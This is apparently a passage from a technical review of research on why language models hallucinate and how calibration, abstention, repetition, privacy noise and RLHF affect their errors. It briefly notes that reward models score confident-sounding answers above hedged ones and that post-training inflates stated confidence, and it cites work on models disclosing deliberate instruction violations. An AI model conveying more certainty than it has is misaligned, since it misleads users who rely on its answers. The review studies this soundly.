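Examples of false statements can also help. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator can be both consistent and broad for every countable collection if its training data includes invalid strings, labeled as invalid, as well as valid ones. In the example with whole numbers, a learner who sees the missing number labeled as invalid knows the target at once. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for using human feedback in post-training. But the feedback must cover the relevant falsehoods, since learning that one date is wrong for a stranger's birthday still leaves 364 possible dates.

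### Repeating some of the training examples

Miao and Kearns tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces errors in practice. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a film record with six items: an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and the year. A bigram model can combine parts of different records, for example by giving a film the wrong director, so it makes false statements even when every record in its training data is true.

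Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate by giving each record a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few records have very many copies and most have few. They drew 10,000 training records at random from all the copies. Changing the shape of the distribution moved the singleton rate from near 0 to near 100 percent, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration rose too, which helps explain why the hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns don't treat the bound as an exact formula, because the relationship varied between models and datasets.

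They then changed the miscalibration without changing the original training sample, so its singleton rate stayed the same. They selected some of the training records and, for each pair of neighbouring items in them, added one to the model's count for that pair. In some cases, doing this for about 6 percent of the records halved the hallucination rate. Doing it for all the records had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

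The next experiments used four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, fine-tuned on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer in one of four sentence patterns. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and the singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Fewer singletons led to faster learning and fewer hallucinations.

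Miao and Kearns then repeated between 5 and 30 percent of the examples up to ten times, either at the start of training or in its last third. In their best-known result, from T5-Small with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40 percent. Their explanation is that the repetition shifted probability towards statements the model had learned with high confidence and away from uncertain ones, among which it can't distinguish facts from plausible falsehoods. In Das and Srivastava's terms, the model innovated less.

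The other models benefited less or needed different timing:

| Model | Repetition at the start | Repetition near the end |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no effect on hallucinations | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | 8 to 10 percent fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations |

Repetition at both stages had little or no effect on any of them. Most of today's assistants are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40 percent figure is probably a poor guide to what developers could expect.

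The intervention also held back accuracy, which Miao and Kearns measured by having the models complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the repetition began, T5-Small's accuracy stayed about the same, while the same model under ordinary training kept improving. The paper's claim that accuracy didn't suffer is therefore true only when compared with accuracy just before the intervention.

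Miao and Kearns didn't measure diversity during fine-tuning, but some loss of it seems likely. If 5 percent of the examples appear ten times each, their copies make up about a third of the training examples. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may tend to bring up the repeated facts, and they advise developers to check which examples they emphasise. They also leave open whether repetition would harm skills that depend on general rules, such as arithmetic. Developers usually remove duplicates to help models generalise, and these experiments with biographies don't show that they should stop.

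### Noise in the training

Differential privacy also makes models miscalibrated, but it pushes their probabilities the other way. It limits how much any single training example can influence a model, usually by adding random noise during training, so that the model can't reveal private details. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues compared it directly with Miao and Kearns's method in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). They trained a bigram model on 200 statements, each combining a person, a food and a place. Of the 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 counted as true.

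Repeating selected statements ten times reduced hallucinations modestly, and more repetition didn't always help more. Adding noise to the model's counts raised hallucinations steadily as the noise grew. The noise applied to every possible pair of neighbouring items, including pairs absent from the training data. Random noise makes about half of those zero counts positive, so the model starts to produce these new combinations. Both changes make the model less calibrated, but only repetition reduced errors, because it concentrates probability on statements in the training data instead of spreading it to new ones. The direction of the miscalibration therefore matters as well as its size.

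Ramesh and colleagues also found more errors in larger models trained with differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. An automatic checker then compared the claims with the original articles. On articles about AI, the checker found support for 37.7 percent of claims from the model trained without privacy, 33.8 percent with moderate privacy and 31.6 percent with stricter privacy. The drop from 37.7 to 33.8 percent wasn't statistically significant. On science articles, the figures were 56.1, 53.6 and 53.5 percent. The gap was larger for VaultGemma, a model that Google pretrained with differential privacy, which scored 43.2 percent on the AI articles, compared with 51.9 percent for a similar model trained without it.

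The private versions of GPT-J also spread their probability over more next tokens, as the bigram experiment would suggest. But this may not be the main cause of their errors, because noise also prevents models from learning facts. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts under strict privacy, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The experiments with larger models can't separate the two causes. The bigram comparison is clearer evidence about the direction of miscalibration, though it uses a much simpler model.

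### When new statements can be true

Reducing innovation costs little if nearly all new statements are false. In science, though, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others, and researchers want a model to propose them. Uzunoglu and colleagues adapted Kalai and Vempala's bound to this situation. They divide unseen statements into promising candidates, each of which is true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Let $\ell$ be the share of the model's innovation that falls on the remainder, and let $D$ be the expected probability that the model gives to true candidates. If no group of equally probable statements mixes candidates with seen statements, then, apart from small error terms,

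$$\alpha(1-\ell)(\text{sr}-\text{Mis}) \;\le\; D \;\le\; \beta(\text{sr}+\text{Mis})$$

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, the miscalibration is 0.03, every candidate has an even chance of being true, and half of the model's innovation falls on the remainder. Then about 4 to 12 percent of the model's statements should be discoveries. The singleton rate, which sets a minimum for errors in the original theorem, here also sets a minimum for discoveries.

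Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In one task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with its composition hidden, and had to name the exact material. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the other task, the model had to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

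The researchers built training sets of equal size in which between 0 and 100 percent of the examples were singletons. Both models made more discoveries in both tasks when more of the training examples were singletons. With 16 attempts at each material, for example, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 percent of the test materials after training without singletons and 27.8 percent after training on singletons only. The trend remained when the researchers held the number of different sets of elements constant, so greater variety in the training data doesn't explain it.

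But these singletons differ from those in the theorem. A material counted as a singleton if no other example had the same set of elements, and a DNA sequence did if no other was very similar. The results therefore show that rare types of example help models discover things, which is a looser claim than the bound makes about individual facts.

Training gpt-oss-20b for three or five passes through the materials data, instead of one, removed the trend. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many. After repeated passes, calibration error also rose with the singleton rate. The researchers had predicted from their bounds that the trend would weaken if this happened. But the experiment is only indirect evidence that miscalibration weakened the trend, because the bounds depend on generative calibration. The researchers instead measured expected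 calibration error, which concerns the model's confidence in its proposed formulas.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-20b on materials held out from the November 2024 data. As the share of singletons grew, the model proposed more materials absent from its training data, and both its discoveries and its hallucinations increased. In a field like this, making the model innovate less would probably prevent some discoveries along with the errors.

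## How declining to answer allows calibrated confidence and few errors

A model that can decline to answer can drop the answers it is unsure of and keep the rest, whereas repeating training examples makes a model produce fewer new statements of every kind. The simplest case is the program that Kalai and colleagues describe, which has a database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no errors, and if it reports 100 percent confidence in each answer it gives, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, although the program isn't generatively calibrated.

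Language models have high confidence in some answers and low confidence in others, so they need a rule for deciding when to answer.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a model attaches a calibrated confidence $q$ to its best answer to each question. We choose a threshold $t$, and the model answers only if $q$ is above it. Among answers with confidence $q$, a fraction $1-q$ are wrong, so

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-q \mid q>t\right] \le 1-t$$

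With a threshold of 90 percent, at most 10 percent of the answers are wrong. The error rate is usually lower because many answers have confidence well above the threshold. For a stranger's birthday, $q$ is 1/365, so even a threshold of 1 percent would stop the model from guessing.

The rule preserves confidence calibration. Whether the model answers depends only on its confidence $q$, so the answers it gives with confidence 0.95 are still right 95 percent of the time. But the model now produces "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in the training data, so the distribution of its text can differ greatly from that of real text while its confidence stays accurate.

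Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that follows this rule at whatever threshold the prompt states. The model doesn't have to report its confidence as a number. An auditor can check for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the model's accuracy and error rates. Tests that give credit for declining could reward this behaviour, and further training could teach it.

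Real confidences are only roughly calibrated, and small discrepancies matter more when a model answers rarely. If the confidence is off by $\epsilon$ on average over all questions, and the model answers a share $\phi$ of them, the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) \le 1-t+\frac{\epsilon}{\phi}$$

If $\epsilon = 0.02$, $t = 0.9$ and a model answers one question in ten, its error rate on those answers could be as high as 30 percent, because all of the overconfidence might lie in the answers that pass the threshold. The bound is also an average over all questions, so a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport can satisfy it overall and still break it on medical questions.

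### Error against coverage

The option of declining is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the history of this option to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best way to trade wrong classifications against the cost of rejecting a case. In the modern version, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out, one part of a system produces answers and another decides whether to give them. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

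$$\phi(t) = \Pr(q>t), \qquad R(t) = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid q>t)$$

Raising $t$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of error against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it; a smaller area is better. If confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, the curve is flat at the overall error rate.

Declining to answer reduces errors much more for some models than for others. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranked each model's answers by the difference in probability between its two most likely options. A Qwen model was wrong on 43.9 percent of the English questions when it answered them all, but its error rate was 9.8 percent when it answered only the fifth it was most confident about. For Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, the same restriction lowered the error rate only from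 63.1 to 44.8 percent. Both models improved less on the Arabic questions, but these came from a different test, so the language may not be the reason.

Qwen would lower its error rate to 9.8 percent by declining to answer four fifths of the English questions, but it would also lose about two thirds of its correct answers.

### Two calibrated models with the same accuracy

Calibration doesn't determine the shape of this curve. For example, two models could both be perfectly calibrated and right on 75 percent of questions. Model A could have confidence 0.95 on half the questions and 0.55 on the other half, while Model B has confidence 0.75 on every question.

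With a threshold of 0.9, model A answers half the questions and gets 5 percent of those wrong. It correctly answers 47.5 percent of all questions, down from 75 percent, so it loses about 37 percent of its correct answers.

Model B has no such option. With any threshold below 0.75 it answers everything and is wrong a quarter of the time, and with a higher threshold it answers nothing. Declining a random half of the questions wouldn't help, because a quarter of the remaining answers would still be wrong. It can avoid errors only by never answering, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that its error rate among answers is then undefined.

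The models differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error doesn't show this difference because it is zero for both. The Brier score differs, at 0.1475 for model A and 0.1875 for model B, but AUROC measures discrimination more directly. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Model A's AUROC is about 0.77 and model B's is 0.5.

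### How many correct answers caution costs

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that poor discrimination is the main reason hallucinations persist in short factual answers. In their view, models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They conjecture that models may be unable to completely separate their correct answers from their errors.

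Their best-known figure is that cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent means discarding 52 percent of valid answers. This figure comes from a simulation, not a language model. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. They chose the distributions to resemble the confidence profiles that Nakkiran and colleagues had reported. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss of valid answers would come from the overlap. The resulting AUROC was 0.71.

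The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including those the simulated model declines. At that point the model answers 36 percent of all questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, so about 12 percent of its answers are wrong. With the same distributions, cutting the error rate among answers to 5 percent would mean discarding about 97 percent of the correct answers.

Model A reaches the same error rate among the answers it gives while withholding only 37 percent of its correct answers, although its AUROC is not much higher. Performance at a strict threshold depends on how many wrong answers have very high confidence, and AUROC is a poor measure of that. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve instead of reporting calibration error or AUROC alone.

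To judge how realistic their simulation is, they collected published AUROC values for factual questions, most of which lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They estimate that at 0.85, reaching the 5 percent target would still mean discarding about 28 percent of valid answers, and that this loss would fall below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. But several of the published values come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

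An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives some evidence about newer models. They had four models from late 2025 or earlier answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If so, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows the results without and with this check, calculated from the published scores. Each model ran with its default settings, so the rows aren't a controlled comparison between models.

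| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 percent | 28 → 9 percent | 28 → 13 percent |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 percent | 44 → 14 percent | 47 → 25 percent |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 percent | 47 → 15 percent | 49 → 29 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 percent | 30 → 20 percent | 45 → 37 percent |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each removed about two thirds of their wrong answers and lost about 14 percent of their correct ones. In the simulation, removing two thirds of the wrong answers would also remove more than a third of the correct ones. So the two models separated right answers from wrong ones better than the simulation suggests, at least on these questions. Their remaining error rates are far from negligible, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

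How much discrimination can improve is an open question. Yona and colleagues report that attempts to read the truth of a statement from a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of question. They also cite work in which training taught models to disclose deliberate violations of their instructions but not their hallucinations. They acknowledge the opposing view that models represent which of their statements are true and that researchers need better tools to find this information.

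### Expressing uncertainty instead of withholding answers

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give its uncertain answers but mark them as uncertain. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to check. If a well-calibrated model has 60 percent confidence in each of a group of answers, about 40 percent of them will be wrong. The model would have to withhold the whole group to avoid those errors, but if it says it is unsure, it can give the reader every answer, including the 60 percent that are correct.

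Yona and colleagues call the goal faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence a model's wording conveys matches its internal confidence. Internal confidence in an answer is the share of repeated samples that don't contradict it. Conveyed confidence is the probability that a reader would assign to the answer from the wording alone, which another language model estimates. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two. Faithful hedging depends only on how consistent a model's answers are, not on whether they are true, so they think this goal is easier to reach than perfect discrimination. Current models are not close to it. On a version of the score that weights each level of confidence equally, 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

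This proposal removes the need to choose one threshold for everybody. Someone settling a bet may be happy with an answer given at 60 percent confidence that a pharmacist would ignore. But a model that hedges still needs to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. Model A's hedges can show readers which half of its answers to trust, while model B can only attach the same warning to everything. Hedging also doesn't help with a false date that a model gives every time, because stating it confidently would still be faithful. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and expect only better knowledge to reduce them.

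### Arguments from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no amount of training or engineering can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a program that returns one output for each input, and assume each input $s$ has exactly one correct output, $f(s)$. Any other output counts as a hallucination. Their argument does not refer to calibration or missing facts.

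The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. Number all the models in some class $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all possible questions $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ as well. Now choose the correct answers so that

$$f(s_i) \notin \{h_0(s_i), h_1(s_i), \dots, h_i(s_i)\}$$

For instance, the correct answer to question 5 is some text that none of models 0 to 5 gives, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question. Every other model is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onwards, and therefore on infinitely many questions. The argument works for any class of models that a program can list, including a class of one. So for every model that a computer can run, there is a computable set of correct answers under which the model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

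The theorem is sound, but $f$ is built to contradict the models. The theorem shows that each model would be wrong if the truth were different in a suitable way, so we can conclude little from it about the questions people actually ask. For example, the theorem allows the correct answer to 3 + 8 to be 12, in which case every pocket calculator that answers 11 would count as hallucinating.

Under this definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination, because it differs from the one correct output. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain, as their database program does. Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they write that one that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether errors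 in a merely possible world should count.

Some of their examples don't depend on an invented truth. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with input length can't list all $2^n$ strings of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet once $n$ is large enough, but it can output that the list is too long.

Imamura (2026) explains in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that computability limits what a program can answer without ever being wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some sentences have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. If a program always stopped and answered "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every disprovable one, its "yes" answers would give a computable way to separate the two groups, whatever it did with the remaining sentences. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such way exists.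 A program that always stops and is never wrong must therefore decline to answer for some sentences that have a proof or a disproof.

The limit is therefore on coverage, and it applies only to subjects as rich as this one. For arithmetic with addition alone, an algorithm can settle every question, though Xu and colleagues note that the time it needs grows doubly exponentially. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

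### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that the number of errors is infinite and ask how likely a user is to encounter one. An infinite set can have a very small probability. For example, if the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., the numbers from 20 upwards have a total probability of less than one in a million.

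They prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as we like, whatever the correct answers are and whatever questions people ask. The model needs enough error-free training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the later questions. The proof constructs a program that memorises its training examples. Very long questions are rare, so failing on them adds little to the probability of a hallucination. With enough data, the training examples will include nearly all the shorter questions.

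The amount of data required is impractical. There are more than $10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters if each character is a letter or a space. Suzuki and colleagues describe the program as a tool for the proof, and they show that no method can do much better without some assumption about the correct answers. Their result therefore shows that having infinitely many errors does not imply a practical problem, but it gives no reason to expect few errors from a model trained on a realistic corpus.

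Their memoriser returns an empty text when it doesn't recognise a question, and they count this as a hallucination. If it returned "I don't know" and we accepted that reply, it would make no errors however little training data it had, and more data would only let it answer more questions. It would then be equivalent to the question-answer database, and the practical problem is how to answer more questions without storing them all.

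### What search changes

A model that can search the web or a document collection can answer questions about facts that appear only once or not at all in its training data, which raises both coverage and accuracy. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because the outside sources give it information about the correct answers beyond its training examples.

Some questions remain unanswerable even with search. Most people's birthdays are not on any website, so a search may return nothing, or the birthday of someone with the same name. Kalai and colleagues also count questions too ambiguous to have one answer as unanswerable. In all these cases the model still has to decide whether to answer or decline, and a poorly calibrated model will still guess. Search also does little to prevent errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters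 in a word.

Other questions require a model to infer the answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* gives the example of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Even when a search finds the right document, the model may misread it or fail to resolve a conflict between two sources.

Yona and colleagues argue that search makes it more important for a model to know how certain it is. Search solves what they call the storage problem but creates a control problem, because the model must decide when to search and how far to trust the results. A model that can't judge its own certainty may look up things it already knows, and they cite several studies in which search agents did this systematically. It may also accept a poor web page over a correct answer it had learned. They warn that a low error rate on tests with search may reflect a good search engine more than the model's good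 judgement, in which case the model's poor judgement becomes apparent when the search fails.

### When the model's picture of the world is wrong

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* argues that abstention and calibration treat only part of the problem. It defines hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output. In one example, an agent has to complete a form on a web page, but its internal model of the page omits the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent may notice that it is unsure and say that it doesn't know how to finish. It then avoids a false statement but still hasn't submitted the form.

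The objection is correct, and it applies to questions as well as to web pages. Raising the threshold never adds a correct answer. It only changes where a model sits on the trade-off between its error rate and the share of questions it answers. Improving that trade-off requires a model that is more accurate or better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Declining is still useful when the question is about a drug dose, because "I don't know" is much better than a wrong number, but for an agent hired to finish a task, it may be worth little more than failing.

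The agent can also be confident in a wrong picture of the world. If it is sure that a page has no "Submit" button when there is one, its confidence will pass any threshold, and it will report that the form can't be sent. Calibration across many pages limits how often the agent makes such confident errors, but it doesn't help the agent find the button on this page.

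## How reinforcement learning from feedback changes calibration

A threshold on confidence keeps errors down only if the confidence is accurate. Base models often have accurate confidence as a by-product of cross-entropy training, but most people use post-trained models. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether or not the new probabilities match how often those answers are right.

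### The reward and the penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $R$ that predicts these choices. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for one comparison as

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

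If two responses' scores differ by 2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 88 percent of the time. The reward model then scores the language model's responses during reinforcement learning.

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so training doesn't need a reward model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward as 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Developers use this reward to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

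A model trained only to raise its reward may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is a base model or one that has already learned from example answers. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability of response $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the new probability and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training then maximises

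$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of leaving it. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

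The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalises.

Braverman and colleagues used a multiplication of the same form to correct drift in long texts. Cross-entropy loss determined the size of their multiplier, so the result moved closer to real text. In reinforcement learning, the reward and $\beta$ determine the multiplier's size, and no term in the objective depends on whether the final probabilities are calibrated.

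Direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same optimum without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward and applies the loss for comparisons directly to the language model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared two Mistral assistants, and the one trained with DPO was less well calibrated.

### How the reward sharpens probabilities

Suppose a calibrated model answers a large group of questions. On each question, it gives one answer with probability 0.6, a second with probability 0.3 and a third with probability 0.1. The first answer is correct on 60% of the questions, the second on 30% and the third on 10%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model can't distinguish the questions any further, the expected rewards of the three answers are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

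With $\beta = 0.1$, the multipliers are $e^6$, $e^3$ and $e^1$, or about 403, 20 and 2.7. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 242, 6.0 and 0.27. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 97.5 percent for the top answer, 2.4 percent for the second and 0.1 percent for the third.

Before this training, a sampled answer was right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, so 54 percent were wrong, compared with about 41 percent afterwards. But the model now gives its top answer almost every time, and that answer is still right on only 60 percent of the questions. The table shows how the outcome depends on $\beta$.

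| $\beta$ | Probability of the top answer | Excess over its accuracy | Sampled answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0 percent | 0 points | 54.0 percent |
| 1 | 68.0 percent | 8.0 points | 51.0 percent |
| 0.3 | 82.3 percent | 22.3 points | 45.8 percent |
| 0.1 | 97.5 percent | 37.5 points | 40.8 percent |
| Close to 0 | 100 percent | 40 points | 40 percent |

Reinforcement learning has only stopped the model from giving its second and third choices. The model has learned nothing new about which answer is right, so errors can't fall below 40 percent. A user could have had the same error rate without reinforcement learning by always taking the starting model's most likely answer, and could still have learned from repeated samples that the answer was doubtful.

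The example assumes that the starting model is calibrated, that training reaches the optimum and that the model must choose one of the three answers. It also assumes that rewards average out over questions the model can't tell apart. On a question repeated often in training, the right answer always gets a reward of 1, so its multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A right answer that started at 10 percent would end above 99.9 percent, and the model's near certainty would be justified. The overconfidence appears on new questions, where the model can only apply what tended to be rewarded on similar ones.

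Answers with equal expected rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum of reinforcement learning. Each date for a stranger's birthday has an expected reward of 1/365, so a model that guessed evenly among the dates before training still does. When it gives a date, it is still wrong 364 times in 365, and repeated samples still show that it is guessing.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

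The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used the probability the model gave each letter from A to D as its confidence in that option. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074.

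Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0 percent. The post-trained model did much better on TruthfulQA, where it repeated fewer common misconceptions, but its calibration on MMLU was worse.

These charts cover one model from 2023 and part of one test. OpenAI disclosed few details of the training, so we can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other post-training steps. The charts also cover only choices among four given options, and provide little evidence about free-form answers or about a model that can decline to answer.

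### Two ways to recover the confidence

Kadavath and colleagues had found similar damage in 2022, in an assistant trained with human feedback. Its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but the same increase in sampling temperature, to 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different tests by flattening the distribution. This suggests that training had mostly sharpened the probabilities, as in the example, and kept much of the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a change of temperature can't repair.

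Another approach is to ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, first found that training with human feedback generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's probabilities. They then gave trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school science questions (SciQ) to five assistants trained with human feedback. They measured confidence both as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed on the most common answer and as the probability that the assistant stated with its answer. The table shows the expected calibration error for each measure.

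| Assistant | Trivia, samples | Trivia, stated | Science, samples | Science, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled confidence for every assistant on trivia, but for only three of the five on science. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each helped on the science questions, where GPT-4's calibration error fell to 0.056. But better calibration didn't always mean better discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy rises as a model answers fewer questions. On trivia, GPT-4's sampled confidence did slightly better than its stated confidence on this measure.

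Wei and colleagues later found the reverse on SimpleQA, where models overstated their confidence and o1-preview's sampled answers came closer to calibration. Question difficulty may explain part of the difference, because an assistant that habitually states a high number will look calibrated on a test where it is usually right. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an error of 0.350.

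### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Sharpening happens even when the reward measures only correctness. Reward models add a second cause of overconfidence, because they can score a response higher for sounding sure.

Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). In one test, reward models scored each response twice, once with high confidence and once with low. They consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, even for bad responses. In another test, the researchers added low confidence to the good response and high confidence to the bad one. The reward models then scored the bad response above the good one much more often than they had without the confidence scores.

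*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the average scores that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave to three kinds of wording. Plain statements scored 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The reward model therefore penalised hedging most and didn't favour emphatic certainty over plain wording. People shown the same kinds of wording relied on plain statements 86 percent of the time, emphatic ones 89 percent and hedged ones less than 10 percent.

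If a developer used these scores directly with $\beta = 1$, then by the formula for the optimum, the difference of 5.9 between plain and hedged wording would multiply the odds of plain wording by about 360. A model that had hedged half of its answers would then hedge fewer than 1 in 300. Developers usually rescale rewards, so the actual effect may be much smaller. The calculation is the same for right and wrong answers.

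It is less clear whether the bias reaches the language model. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of existing models on multiple-choice questions and found that stated confidences varied more before training on human preferences and clustered near the top of the scale afterward. Their summary describes a general decline in calibration, but the results of their own training runs were more mixed. When they trained Llama3-8B in the ordinary way and compared it with its starting version on six tests, with and without written reasoning, the expected calibration error of its stated confidence fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. With Mistral-7B, the error rose in five of six comparisons on mathematics, science and common-sense questions, but never by more than 0.014.

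Better accuracy explains at least some of the improvement in Llama3-8B's calibration. On school mathematics with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Each time the two add up to nearly 1, as they would if the model stated almost 100 percent confidence on every problem. Its AUROC was about 0.52, so its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

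A variant of this experiment tests the bias more directly. The ordinary training prompts never included a request for the model's confidence, so the reward model hadn't scored any stated confidence levels. In the variant, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included this request. Llama3-8B then had a higher calibration error than its starting version in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.59. So the bias appears to harm stated confidence when the reward model scores it. Leng and colleagues reduced the error by changing the reward, and later work has developed this approach further.

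### Reasoning models

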